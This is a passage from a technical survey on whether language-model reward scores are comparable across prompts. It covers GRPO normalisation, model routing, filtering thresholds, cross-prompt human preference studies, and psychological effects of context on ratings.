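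*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias towards very easy and very hard questions, and proposed a revised method without the division, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a very small σ can make the gradients unstable. The division shifts weight towards the extremes, but evenly split groups still count for most. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a prompt's whole update is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. Other things being equal, a group split 7–1 therefore moves the policy 66 per cent as much as an even split under GRPO, and 44 per cent as much under Dr. GRPO. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says GRPO gives almost no weight to evenly split groups and favours almost unanimous ones. That is true of the advantage of a single response, since the only right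 answer out of eight gets 2.6 while each right answer in an even split gets 1, but the almost unanimous group has just one such response.

The size of the shift depends on the number of responses per prompt. Bay and Yearick used the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate how much of the training signal comes from problems that a model solves less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time. In the limit of large groups, the division raises that share from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. In their simulation with groups of eight, it rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent, because the responses to these problems are often all correct or all wrong, and such groups have no effect.

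The experimental evidence for dropping the division is modest. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reported much shorter wrong answers after the change, but it also removed a correction for response length, so that result is weak evidence about the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) changed only the division and found that dropping it raised scores for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found no clear difference on a set of opinion questions with two responses per prompt, and slightly worse results from dividing when there were four. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the division also doesn't fix a separate problem, a bias in the advantages that arises when training skips unanimous groups.

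One reason to keep the division by σ is that in Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 problems, the hardest quarter reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with it and 0.88 without it. Part of this difference may come from step size, because σ is never more than ½ for right-or-wrong rewards, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. The factor can reach nearly 3 in groups of eight and about 10 in groups of 64 to 128, according to calculations in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

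Dividing each prompt's rewards by their spread can also help when the rewards are learned from human preferences. If annotator noise has given each prompt its own arbitrary unit, the division removes it. But the new unit depends on how much the policy's responses happen to vary. When eight answers to a prompt are almost identical, the division magnifies trivial differences between them until they count as much as the difference between safe and dangerous advice on another prompt.

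Dropping the division means relying on the reward's own unit, so somebody has to justify that unit. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, where they trained models on writing and decision support. Their reward combines a weighted checklist written for each prompt, an overall mark and automatic checks, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the 0-to-1 scale for fit considered earlier, the checklist does not distinguish trivial requests from vital ones.

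### Routing between models

Another use that needs a common unit is routing, which means choosing which of several language models should answer a prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, predict the average reward that each model would earn on the prompt and choose the model i with the highest value of:

(expected reward of model i on x) − λ · (cost of model i)

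Here λ is the reward needed to justify a unit of cost. An offset raises the expected reward of every model by the same amount, so it doesn't change the choice. A multiplier can change the choice only if cost matters (λ > 0). Suppose a large model would improve the recipe by 1 and the email by 2, and that its extra cost times λ is 1.5. The router sends the email to the large model and the recipe to a small one. If correcting for annotator noise changes the gains to 2 for the recipe and 1 for the email, the router should do the opposite.

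Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested the method on five open models, assuming cost was proportional to the number of parameters. At a given cost, their router did better than sending every prompt to one model. But they measured success with the same reward model that guided the routing, so the test couldn't show whether a point of reward was worth the same on different prompts. They also ran a version on multiple-choice questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In that version, a point of reward always means one correct answer, although some questions may matter more than others.

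### Filters, thresholds and averages

Offsets matter when a developer directly compares rewards from different prompts, for example to keep the top 30 per cent of a large pool of responses as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that changing the offsets can noticeably change the quality of the responses that a filter keeps. The developer also has to decide what a difference in reward between prompts should represent, since a filter that ranked responses by worth might throw out nearly all the poems.

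A developer who keeps only the response pairs with the largest reward gaps for preference training needs rewards to have a common unit across prompts, but not a common level. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so that prompt's offset cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

Acceptance thresholds also depend on the level of the reward. A chatbot might show its best answer only if the reward exceeds 1.5, and otherwise say it can't help. If the recipes score 0 and 1 and the emails score 0 and 2, only the better email passes. Adding 5 to both recipe scores doesn't change which recipe is best, but both now pass, so the user sees the better one. As with any judgment of acceptability, though, only the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers has to be at the same score on every prompt.

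Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how well a reward threshold carries over to other data. For each of six reward models, they set a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the responses to half of their HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the thresholds kept between 26 and 35 per cent. On HelpSteer2, a later collection with responses from different sources, they kept between 46 and 60 per cent for five of the six models. The later responses may be better, so this increase isn't necessarily an error. They also set a separate threshold to limit unhelpful responses. For four of the six models, the share of accepted responses that annotators had rated below 2 stayed within five percentage points of its original value.

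People often rank systems by their average reward. If all the systems answer the same prompts, offsets cancel when one average is subtracted from another, but units still matter. For example, if one system beats another by 1 on recipes and loses by 2 on emails, tripling the recipe rewards moves it from second place to first. If the systems answer different prompts, the offsets stay in the averages. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts in 20 random arrangements. The ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the arrangements, depending on the reward model.

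Offsets may not be the only cause of those changes, because some mixes may be harder or may suit particular systems. Even comparable levels wouldn't make such a contest fair, just as a shared marking scale doesn't make an easy exam equal to a hard one. Comparable levels also aren't enough to interpret an average. Suppose one system scores 0 and 3 on its two prompts and another scores 2 and 2. The second has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. If only levels are comparable, the squared scores are equally valid because squaring keeps the scores in the same order, but the first system now leads by 4.5 to 4.

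### When answers determine later prompts

Offsets cancelled in training because the policy had no influence on which prompts arose. In a conversation, the policy does influence the prompts, because the prompt for the second turn is everything written so far, including the policy's first response. The distribution of prompts then depends on the policy, and so does the term Σ_x p(x) c(x), which was previously constant.

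Madhow and colleagues describe the optimal policy for a model that produces its output in steps. It weights each step by the exponential of the soft value of the state that the step leads to. This value summarises the rewards available from there on. For a two-turn conversation in which each first response y₁ leads to one known follow-up prompt x₂, and each turn earns its own reward, similar reasoning gives:

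π\*(y₁ | x₁) ∝ π_ref(y₁ | x₁) exp([r(x₁, y₁) + V(x₂)]/β), where V(x₂) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y | x₂) exp(r(x₂, y)/β)

Adding an offset c(x₂) to the second-turn rewards adds the same offset to V(x₂). Different first responses lead to different follow-up prompts, so the factor exp(c(x₂)/β) no longer cancels.

Suppose a user asks about an overdue tax bill. The policy can explain the options, which gets a reward of 1 and leads to a question about penalties, or offer cheerful sympathy, which gets 0 and leads to small talk. The reference model does each half the time, β is 1, and both follow-up prompts have the same value. The trained policy explains the options 73 per cent of the time. If the reward model adds an arbitrary offset of 2 to every response in small talk, that falls to 27 per cent, because the policy learns to steer conversations towards prompts with high offsets.

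Subtracting each later prompt's average reward would remove the offset, but it would also remove real information. A clear first answer may be valuable because it leads to a conversation in which good answers are easier to give. Turn-by-turn training therefore requires a common level for comparing one follow-up with another. A developer can avoid this requirement by giving the whole conversation a single reward that depends on the opening prompt and everything after it. Any offset then depends only on the opening prompt, which the policy doesn't choose.

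### The uses compared

| Use of the reward | Effect of an offset on one prompt | Effect of a multiplier on one prompt | What must be comparable across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | None | None | Nothing |
| Counting wins on the same prompts | None | None | Nothing |
| Routing when cost doesn't matter | None | None | Nothing |
| KL-penalised training, each prompt on its own | None | Changes that prompt's β | Units, if β is to mean the same everywhere |
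| Training one network on a fixed mix of prompts | None on the optimum, but may add noise | Changes the prompt's weight | Units |
| GRPO with division by σ | None | None | Nothing in the reward, but σ imposes a unit |
| GRPO without division | None | Changes the prompt's weight | Units |
| Routing with a cost | None | Changes when a costly model is worth using | Units |
| Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps | None | Changes which pairs remain | Units |
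| Comparing averages on the same prompts | Cancels | Can change the ranking | Units |
| Keeping the top share of responses across prompts | Changes which responses remain | Changes which responses remain | Levels |
| Acceptance threshold or abstention | Changes what passes | Changes what passes, unless the bar is at zero | The level of the bar |
| Comparing averages on different prompts | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking | Levels and units, and the prompts must be equally hard |
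| Turn-by-turn training on conversations | Steers the policy towards some prompts | Changes the weight of each turn | Levels and units |

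## Can people choose between answers to different prompts?

Filters, acceptance thresholds and turn-by-turn training all need rewards to have a common baseline across prompts, and preferences between answers to the same prompt can't establish one. The obvious remedy is to ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts. They will nearly always pick one, but their choices are useful only if other people tend to agree, if they would choose the same way a week later, and if the choices fit into a single order. So far, researchers have directly measured only agreement between annotators.

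### The direct test

Bansal and colleagues collected 2,000 human comparisons through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used two public datasets, TL;DR (Reddit posts with short summaries) and Anthropic-Helpful (requests to an AI assistant). Each prompt came with two responses, which annotators saw together in same-prompt comparisons. For cross-prompt comparisons, the researchers picked one of the two at random and paired it with a response to another prompt from the same dataset. Two annotators who had passed a qualification test judged each pair for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and could answer "equal" if neither response seemed better.

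The researchers also had ChatGPT (in its GPT-3.5 Turbo version) judge about 50,000 pairs. For cross-prompt pairs, its instructions were to choose the response that better answered its own prompt, which is the sense of "better" called fit earlier. The agreement rates were:

| Dataset | Two people, same prompt | Two people, different prompts | Person and ChatGPT, same prompt | Person and ChatGPT, different prompts |
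|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| Dialogues | 70.1% | 68.8% | 72% | 71% |

Bansal and colleagues write that human agreement on cross-prompt pairs averaged 68 per cent, but the two figures in their table, 62 and 68.8 per cent, average 65.4. The table is probably right, because its four human figures match the overall human average it reports, 67.5 per cent. The difference matters a little, since 68 per cent would make cross-prompt comparisons look almost as reliable as same-prompt ones, which averaged 69.5 per cent.

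On dialogues they look almost as reliable. If each of the four conditions had 500 comparisons, the 1.3-point drop is well within sampling error, while the 7-point drop on summaries is a little over twice its standard error. One possible reason for the larger drop is the extra reading. An annotator comparing two summaries of one Reddit post reads only that post, but comparing summaries of different posts requires reading both posts and remembering what each summary left out.

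Even 62 per cent agreement is far above chance. Two people answering at random, choosing "equal" 29 per cent of the time and otherwise picking either response with equal probability, would agree on about 34 per cent of pairs. It is also not far below the rate for ordinary same-prompt comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The 62 and 71.4 per cent figures aren't strictly comparable, because agreement depends on how many options annotators have and how different the responses are.

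### When a loser beats a winner

Bansal and colleagues then compared the cross-prompt choices with the same-prompt ones. In some cross-prompt pairs, both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost. Same-prompt labels can't be used to tell which response in such a pair is better, but annotators chose one in 71 per cent of cases and answered "equal" in the other 29.

Other pairs matched a winning answer to one prompt with a losing answer to another. Annotators did not prefer the winning answer in about 48 per cent of these pairs. They preferred the losing answer in 19 per cent and rated the two equal in 28 per cent (the figures are rounded). Bansal and colleagues were surprised, and concluded that annotators' preferences depend on the context of the comparison. They drew this conclusion about both people and ChatGPT, so the percentages may include ChatGPT's judgments.

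Consistent judgments could still produce this result. Suppose one post has two good summaries, worth 8 and 7 out of 10, and another has two poor ones, worth 4 and 3. In same-prompt comparisons, the summary worth 7 loses and the one worth 4 wins, even though the first is better.

A response that loses on its own prompt should quite often beat the winner on another, even when no prompt has better responses than any other on average. If two responses are drawn for each of two prompts with the same spread of quality, and annotators never make mistakes, the loser on the first prompt beats the winner on the second only when the best two of the four responses both belong to the first prompt. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the best two, so this should happen one time in six, or 17 per cent.

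Excluding ties, the loser won about 27 per cent of Bansal and colleagues' mixed pairs (19 out of 71). Differences between prompts could explain the excess. If half of the variance in quality lies between prompts, and quality is normally distributed, error-free annotators would prefer the loser about 27 per cent of the time. But ordinary mistakes could also explain it, since an error rate of 15 per cent in the cross-prompt choices would produce about the same figure even if quality didn't differ between prompts. So we can't tell from the 48 per cent whether annotators apply one standard across prompts.

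Annotators called a winner and a loser equal almost as often as they did two winners, 28 per cent of the time against 29. This is harder to explain, because a winner and a loser should differ more in quality, on average, than two winners do, and so should tie less often. Perhaps some annotators chose "equal" when they couldn't compare the two responses, which in Chang's terms would be incomparability or parity.

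The annotators' explanations suggest that they may apply a coarser test when prompts differ. In the example of the itchy dog and the chili recipes, the advice to give the dog a bath lost to a response to the same prompt that listed possible causes and suggested a vet, and the annotator's reason was about thoroughness. The same advice beat the chili response simply because it answered the question. Both choices are sensible, but the second relies on a test closer to acceptability than to fit. If annotators often use this test when prompts differ, cross-prompt choices will separate answers from non-answers well but will be much less informative about two competent answers.

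### Would people repeat their choices?

Bansal and colleagues didn't ask anyone to judge a pair twice, so the agreement between their annotators doesn't show whether each would make the same choice again. People are not very consistent even on same-prompt comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, asked ten participants to repeat 75 same-prompt judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. Choices that participants had marked as slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers left them out of later tests.

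Two people can also agree for a reason that has little to do with quality, such as a shared preference for longer answers. Repeated judgments wouldn't reveal this either, since a person can make the same mistake each time.

A stricter test is whether choices form cycles. Suppose an annotator compares responses to three different prompts and prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. But a few cycles don't show that the responses lack a common scale, because noise also produces cycles. Someone who chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. If the three responses lie on one scale at intervals of 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-scored response a 73, 73 and 88 per cent chance of being preferred in the three comparisons, and about 13 per cent of triples should still be cycles.

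The direction of the cycles is more revealing. Writing P(a, b) for the chance that annotators prefer a to b, the Bradley–Terry model implies that:

P(a, b) · P(b, c) · P(c, a) = P(b, a) · P(c, b) · P(a, c)

In the Bradley–Terry model, P(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b, and P(a, b)/P(b, a) is the exponential of a's score minus b's. The three score differences around a loop add up to zero, so noise should produce cycles equally often in both directions. If one direction is clearly more common, no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the choices.

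A change of covering value would produce such a bias. For example, a poem might fit its prompt very well, a guide to a tax form fairly well, and a medical answer less well, while the medical answer is worth the most and the poem the least. An annotator who judges by fit unless the difference in stakes is glaring would choose the poem over the tax guide, the tax guide over the medical answer, and the medical answer over the poem. Each choice is defensible, but together they form a cycle, and adding annotators who judge the same way would reproduce it.

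Nobody seems to have run this test on answers to different prompts. Bansal and colleagues' data are poorly suited to it because they made only about as many cross-prompt pairs as they had responses, so three responses would rarely all have been paired with one another. The test would take little annotation. Thirty responses, each to a different prompt, make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a few dozen annotators could judge every pair.

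### How different can the prompts be?

Bansal and colleagues' annotators compared summaries only with other summaries, and dialogues only with other dialogues. The dialogues ranged in topic from dogs to chili, but all were requests for help from an assistant. The results therefore don't cover comparisons between a poem and medical advice, or the even harder case of a proof and a condolence letter. Bansal and colleagues expected trouble with very dissimilar prompts. Most of their annotators also lived in the United States or Canada, so the agreement rates may partly reflect a shared culture.

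Nobody appears to have repeated the human test in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent evidence is in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyses PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers looked at seven pairs of similar prompts. In four pairs, they judged one prompt to be clearly more harmful, but individual annotators rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9 per cent of cases. In the other three pairs, the prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

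The low rate of clear reversals is some evidence that people can usually order two different prompts by harm when one is plainly worse. But people rated the harm in each prompt separately, and the paired prompts had similar subjects. Choosing between two responses shown side by side could be more reliable, because the annotator sees both before deciding, or less reliable if the prompts have little in common.

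Ghafouri and colleagues also give a reason to collect repeated judgments. In another dataset, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer from someone with no real opinion. Some cross-prompt choices could be non-attitudes too, because an annotator who is required to choose between a good chili recipe and good advice about a dog will pick one even if they have never thought about which is better.

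### Training on cross-prompt choices

If cross-prompt choices contain information, a model trained on them should improve. To test this, Bansal and colleagues devised joint preference optimisation (JPO), a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Where DPO uses the probability of a response given the prompt, JPO uses the joint probability of the prompt and response, so its implied reward has two terms:

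β log(p(x, y)/p_ref(x, y)) = β log(p(y | x)/p_ref(y | x)) + β log(p(x)/p_ref(x))

The first term is the DPO reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it is a prompt offset. In a same-prompt comparison the offset cancels and JPO becomes DPO, as Bansal and colleagues prove. In a cross-prompt comparison it remains, so training can change it. The model can then use the offset to represent the difference in level between prompts, but in an odd way, since it can satisfy a cross-prompt label by assigning a higher probability to the winning response's prompt, without changing how it answers either prompt.

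The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on ChatGPT's labels rather than the human ones. ChatGPT also judged the results, by comparing the trained models' answers to 500 new prompts with reference answers from the datasets. The win rates were:

| Training method | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt choices | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO, responses marked good or bad | 71.4% | 71.5% |
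| JPO, same-prompt and cross-prompt choices | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO had about twice as many comparisons as DPO. But on summaries it still reached 71.9 per cent when the researchers held the total fixed and made half of the comparisons cross-prompt, and 71.7 per cent with only cross-prompt comparisons. So for this task, cross-prompt labels from ChatGPT were at least as useful as same-prompt ones.

It is less clear that the cross-prompt choices helped by putting prompts on a common scale. KTO (2024) never compares two responses directly, yet it came within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries. JPO also beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of varied instructions, even though nobody had made cross-prompt choices for that run. The researchers paired winners on some prompts with losers on others and labelled every winner as better, although their own annotation study had found that annotators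 fail to prefer the winner in nearly half of such pairs. Since JPO improved even with these labels, it probably benefits from more varied contrasts between good and bad answers. Its gains are therefore weak evidence that people can rank answers to different prompts.

### Why larger gaps should help

Sun and colleagues make a theoretical case for cross-prompt comparisons. They assume that an annotator's chance of choosing the better response rises with the gap between the two responses' true scores. That chance is one half when the scores are equal, and each further increase in the gap raises it by less than the one before. Under these assumptions, they prove that annotators label randomly chosen cross-prompt pairs at least as accurately, on average, as randomly chosen same-prompt pairs.

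Two factors affect the result. The first is that prompts may differ in their average score. Two answers to an easy question may both be good, and two answers to a hard one may both be poor. In that case, the gap in score is wider between answers to different prompts than between answers to the same prompt.

Second, responses may vary more on some prompts than on others. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. The gap between two random responses then has a standard deviation of 1.4 on the first prompt and 4.2 on the second, or 2.8 on average. For a pair with one response from each prompt, it is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. The cross-prompt pairs are also more similar in difficulty. Annotators make fewer mistakes on moderately easy pairs than on a mixture of very easy and very hard ones, because widening a gap helps less when the gap is already large.

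Sun and colleagues state the theorem for any family of symmetric, single-peaked score distributions that differ only in centre and width. Their proof assumes that the difference between two scores has a distribution of the same shape as the scores, but √2 times as wide. This is true for normal distributions but not for the family in general, so the proof as written is safest for normal scores.

More accurate labels are not always more informative. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that a game between a chess champion and a beginner says little about either player. They measure what a comparison contributes by its Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data pin down a model's parameters. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features Φ, each comparison adds:

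(Φ₁ − Φ₂)(Φ₁ − Φ₂)ᵀ · p(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) falls as the gap widens, from 0.25 for an even match to 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.10 for a gap of 2. But the first part grows when the two responses have very different features, as responses to different prompts tend to. Cross-prompt pairs also give information about the weights of prompt-only features, which same-prompt pairs leave undetermined.

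### Simulated annotators

Both groups of experiments support the theory, but their labels came from reward models rather than people. Sun and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the true ones and added labeling mistakes that became rarer as the gap between two responses' scores grew. They then trained new reward models on 40,000 labels and used each to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt. Across two datasets and six language models, the reward models trained on cross-prompt labels picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt labels.

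The advantage of cross-prompt labels depended on how similar the responses to each prompt were. When the researchers compared the two middle-ranked of ten responses, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt labels worked much better. When they compared the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt labels added little. The gaps between randomly paired responses were similar to those between the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that the advantage could matter in practice.

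Shen and colleagues found similar gains when a program chose which pairs to label. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts give 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs and, by their count, about 25 million cross-prompt pairs. With all eight methods of choosing pairs, the reward model learned more efficiently when pairs could cross prompts. The largest improvement came from a method that picks the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain under the current reward model.

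A reward model is an ideal annotator for this purpose because it is built to score every response on a single scale. It compares a chili recipe with advice about a dog by subtracting one score from the other, as it would for two chili recipes. This avoids the difficulties human annotators can have in choosing whether to judge fit or worth, and the fatigue of reading a second prompt. If developers trained the model on same-prompt preferences, some of its score levels are arbitrary, but the simulation treats them as correct.

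Shen and colleagues also measured success only within prompts. One measure was picking the best of 500 responses, and the other was the rank correlation between learned and true scores on each prompt. Neither requires scores to be comparable across prompts. The simulations show that cross-prompt labels can teach a reward model to rank answers to one prompt, but they don't test whether the learned scores would match human judgments across prompts.

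### When the advantage disappears

The theorem assumes that annotators detect a given score gap equally well whether the two answers are to the same prompt or to different prompts. Sun and colleagues' main example shows how much the result depends on this assumption. If the chance of a correct label is σ(k · gap) and scores are normal, average accuracy depends only on k²v. Here, gap is the absolute difference between the two scores, k is the annotator's sensitivity (the inverse of the noise s in the earlier formula), and v is the variance of the signed difference between the scores.

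With k at 1, same-prompt differences with a variance of 1 give an accuracy of 67.5 per cent. Suppose differences between prompts double that variance. Accuracy then rises to 72.5 per cent, a gain of 5 points from the same number of labels. (Sun and colleagues attach these figures to the variance of a single response's score, but they fit the variance of the difference between two scores. The effect of doubling it is as described.)

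Now let sensitivity fall when the prompts differ. The gain disappears when k²v is the same for both kinds of comparison:

k_cross / k_same = √(v_same / v_cross)

When the variance doubles, this ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. An annotator who is 29 per cent less sensitive across prompts therefore labels cross-prompt pairs as accurately as same-prompt pairs, at 67.5 per cent. If sensitivity falls further, cross-prompt labels are less accurate.

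The break-even point depends on the between-prompt share, which is the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between prompts and not among responses to the same prompt. If all prompts have the same spread of scores, v_same/v_cross equals 1 minus this share:

| Between-prompt share | Cross-prompt accuracy at equal sensitivity | Loss of sensitivity that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | None |
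| 25% | 69.5% | 13% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 29% |
| 75% | 77.8% | 50% |
| 90% | 84.3% | 68% |

Cross-prompt labels can remain useful despite a large loss of sensitivity only when prompts differ greatly in level. But such large differences may also mean that the prompts are of very different kinds, and that is when we would expect sensitivity to fall most. A mixture of easy and hard arithmetic questions might have a high between-prompt share and still be easy to judge, whereas a mixture of poems and medical questions might have a high share but be harder to judge.

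Bansal and colleagues' agreement rates are the only human evidence on this point from language models, and they are discouraging for summaries. Agreement fell from 69 per cent on same-prompt pairs to 62 per cent on cross-prompt pairs. If annotators had been equally sensitive to differences in both cases and had shared one idea of quality, the wider gaps in cross-prompt pairs should have made them agree at least as often. Either they found it harder to see differences between summaries of different posts, or they weighed those differences differently. For dialogues, the fall was too small to interpret. The "equal" option makes both results less clear, since two people can agree about which response is slightly better and still disagree about whether to call it a tie.

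Research on image and video quality is more encouraging. In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018) asked 15 viewers to compare compressed videos of different scenes and say which had better quality, judging by compression artefacts. (MOS is the mean opinion score, an average of viewers' ratings.) Without these cross-scene comparisons, the scores estimated from viewers' choices rose with the ratings within each scene, but the slope differed from scene to scene. Adding cross-scene comparisons brought the scenes closer to one scale and made the estimated scores more precise. They also ran an experiment with extra comparisons within scenes to separate the effect of crossing scenes from the effect of having more data.

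*Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) cites earlier work in which comparisons across images were about as difficult as comparisons within one. This is close to the equal sensitivity that the theorem requires. However, in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (2019), Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues write that keeping to one image simplifies the observers' task. They call comparisons across images time-consuming but consider some of them necessary for a common scale.

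Viewers in these studies had two advantages over someone comparing a poem with medical advice. They judged only the damage done by compression, which means the same thing in every video. Each damaged video also had an undamaged original, so matching the original counted as perfect quality in every scene. Most prompts have no such original. The closest equivalent is a reference answer, but a reference summary of a Reddit post, for example, is only one of many good summaries, some of which may be better.

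## How do anchors and order change the score a person gives?

Absolute ratings let us compare responses to different prompts without anyone reading them side by side, but only if a rater would give a response the same score whatever else they had just read. Decades of experiments suggest that people don't score this way. This also affects reward models trained on absolute ratings, because they learn a definite offset for each prompt from the average score that raters gave its responses.

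### Range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in 1965 to explain how a rating depends on its context. In this theory a rating is a compromise between two habits. People divide the range between the worst and best items into equal steps, and they also try to use each part of the scale about equally often. For item i in a set of N items:

J_i = w·R_i + (1 − w)·F_i, where R_i = (s_i − s_min)/(s_max − s_min) and F_i = (rank_i − 1)/(N − 1)

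Here s_i is the item's quality, ranks count up from the worst item, and the judgment J_i runs from 0 to 1. Rufus Pollock's *Theories of contextual judgement* gives the weight w as about 0.5, based on experimental evidence.

Suppose a rater scores five responses to one prompt, with true qualities of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and judges them only against each other. The response of quality 6 is two thirds of the way up the range (R = 0.67) and three quarters of the way up the ranking (F = 0.75), so with equal weights it scores 0.71. The responses to a second prompt have qualities of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Here a response of quality 6 is a quarter of the way up by both measures, so it scores 0.25.

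| True quality | Score on the first prompt | Score on the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | |
| 3 | 0.21 | |
| 4 | 0.42 | |
| 5 | | 0 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 7 | | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 9 | | 1.00 |

Neither levels nor units are comparable across the two columns. A response of quality 4 on the first prompt scores higher than one of quality 6 on the second, and an improvement from 6 to 8 adds 0.29 on the first prompt but 0.50 on the second. The second prompt's responses are much better on average (7 against 4.6), but their average score is almost the same (0.50 against 0.47). This is the most worrying result for reward modelling, because a reward model trained on these ratings would learn that the two prompts have almost the same level.

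Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, kept the range fixed and changed only how the items were spread within it. They asked 520 students to rate the darkness of 11 dot patterns on one sheet. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, were the same for everyone. The other five were light on about half of the sheets and dark on the rest. Counting from the lightest, the pattern with 40 dots ranked ninth on the sheets with more light patterns and fourth on the others. If range and rank have equal weight, the theory predicts that its ratings should differ by a quarter of the scale.

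The ratings had the general shape that the theory predicts. The spacing between ratings also differed between the two sheets. On the lighter sheet, students rated the patterns with 12 and 18 dots further apart than those with 60 and 90, and on the darker sheet they did the reverse.

The shift appeared even when the instructions told students to call the lightest pattern 1 and the darkest 100. Another 363 students chose their own numbers to estimate how dark each pattern was relative to a standard worth 100. Their answers also depended on the other patterns, and were much higher when the examples in the instructions went up to 900 than when they stopped at 300.

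Psychologists still disagree about how an item's rank within its group affects its score. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* discusses a 2021 study by Putnam-Farr and Morewedge, who found no significant effect of rank and proposed that people compare a salary with the group's average and extremes. The paper responds that their experiments were not designed to give rank a powerful test. The dispute matters little for pooled ratings, because on either view the same item gets a different score when it is judged alongside different items.

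### Judging each item against the last

Range-frequency theory treats the whole set as the context. In 2005 Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater proposed a more local account, to explain why people are so poor at naming, say, which of ten tones they have just heard. On their view people keep no lasting scale in memory. They judge how far the new item differs from the last one and adjust the last answer accordingly, but traces of the previous comparison leak into the current one. A simplified version is:

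score_t = score_(t−1) + (q_t − q_(t−1)) + α(q_(t−1) − q_(t−2))

Here q is quality and α is the size of the leak. Suppose α is 0.2 and the rater has scored the last item correctly. After items of quality 0 and then 4, an item of quality 2 gets a score of 4 − 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. After 4 and then 0, it gets 0 + 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The score moves towards the item just before, which psychologists call assimilation, and away from the one before that, which they call contrast. Because each score starts from the last, mistakes also carry forward. Experimenters usually prevent errors from accumulating by telling people the right answer after each tone, but annotators seldom get this feedback.

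Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for both effects in existing datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017). They predicted each label from the same worker's previous label, controlling for an expert label or, for translations, the average of many workers' scores. If order had no influence, the previous label should not improve the prediction.

In two tasks with yes-or-no labels, workers tended to avoid repeating the label they had just given. One task asked whether a sentence followed from another, and the other asked which of two events happened first. Among reasonably accurate workers, giving a label cut the odds of giving it again by about 16 per cent in the first task and 43 per cent in the second. This could be a contrast effect, or it could be the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect even a short run of answers to be balanced.

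When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, their scores moved toward the previous score they had given, an effect called assimilation. Among reliable workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by only 0.03 standard deviations, and the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, the effect was 0.19. In ratings of the emotions in news headlines, Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect of the previous score for any single emotion. Workers rated six other qualities between one rating of an emotion and the next, which may have weakened the previous score's influence.

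Assimilation seems to occur outside paid annotation too. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, studied two rating websites, one of them with about a million film ratings. After they adjusted for each item's and each user's average, more than 70 per cent of users tended to follow high ratings with high ones and low with low. When they shuffled each user's ratings, fewer than half showed this pattern. But the users chose what to rate and when, so someone who loves westerns and rates five in a row would produce the same pattern without any bias.

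### Scoring before seeing the rest

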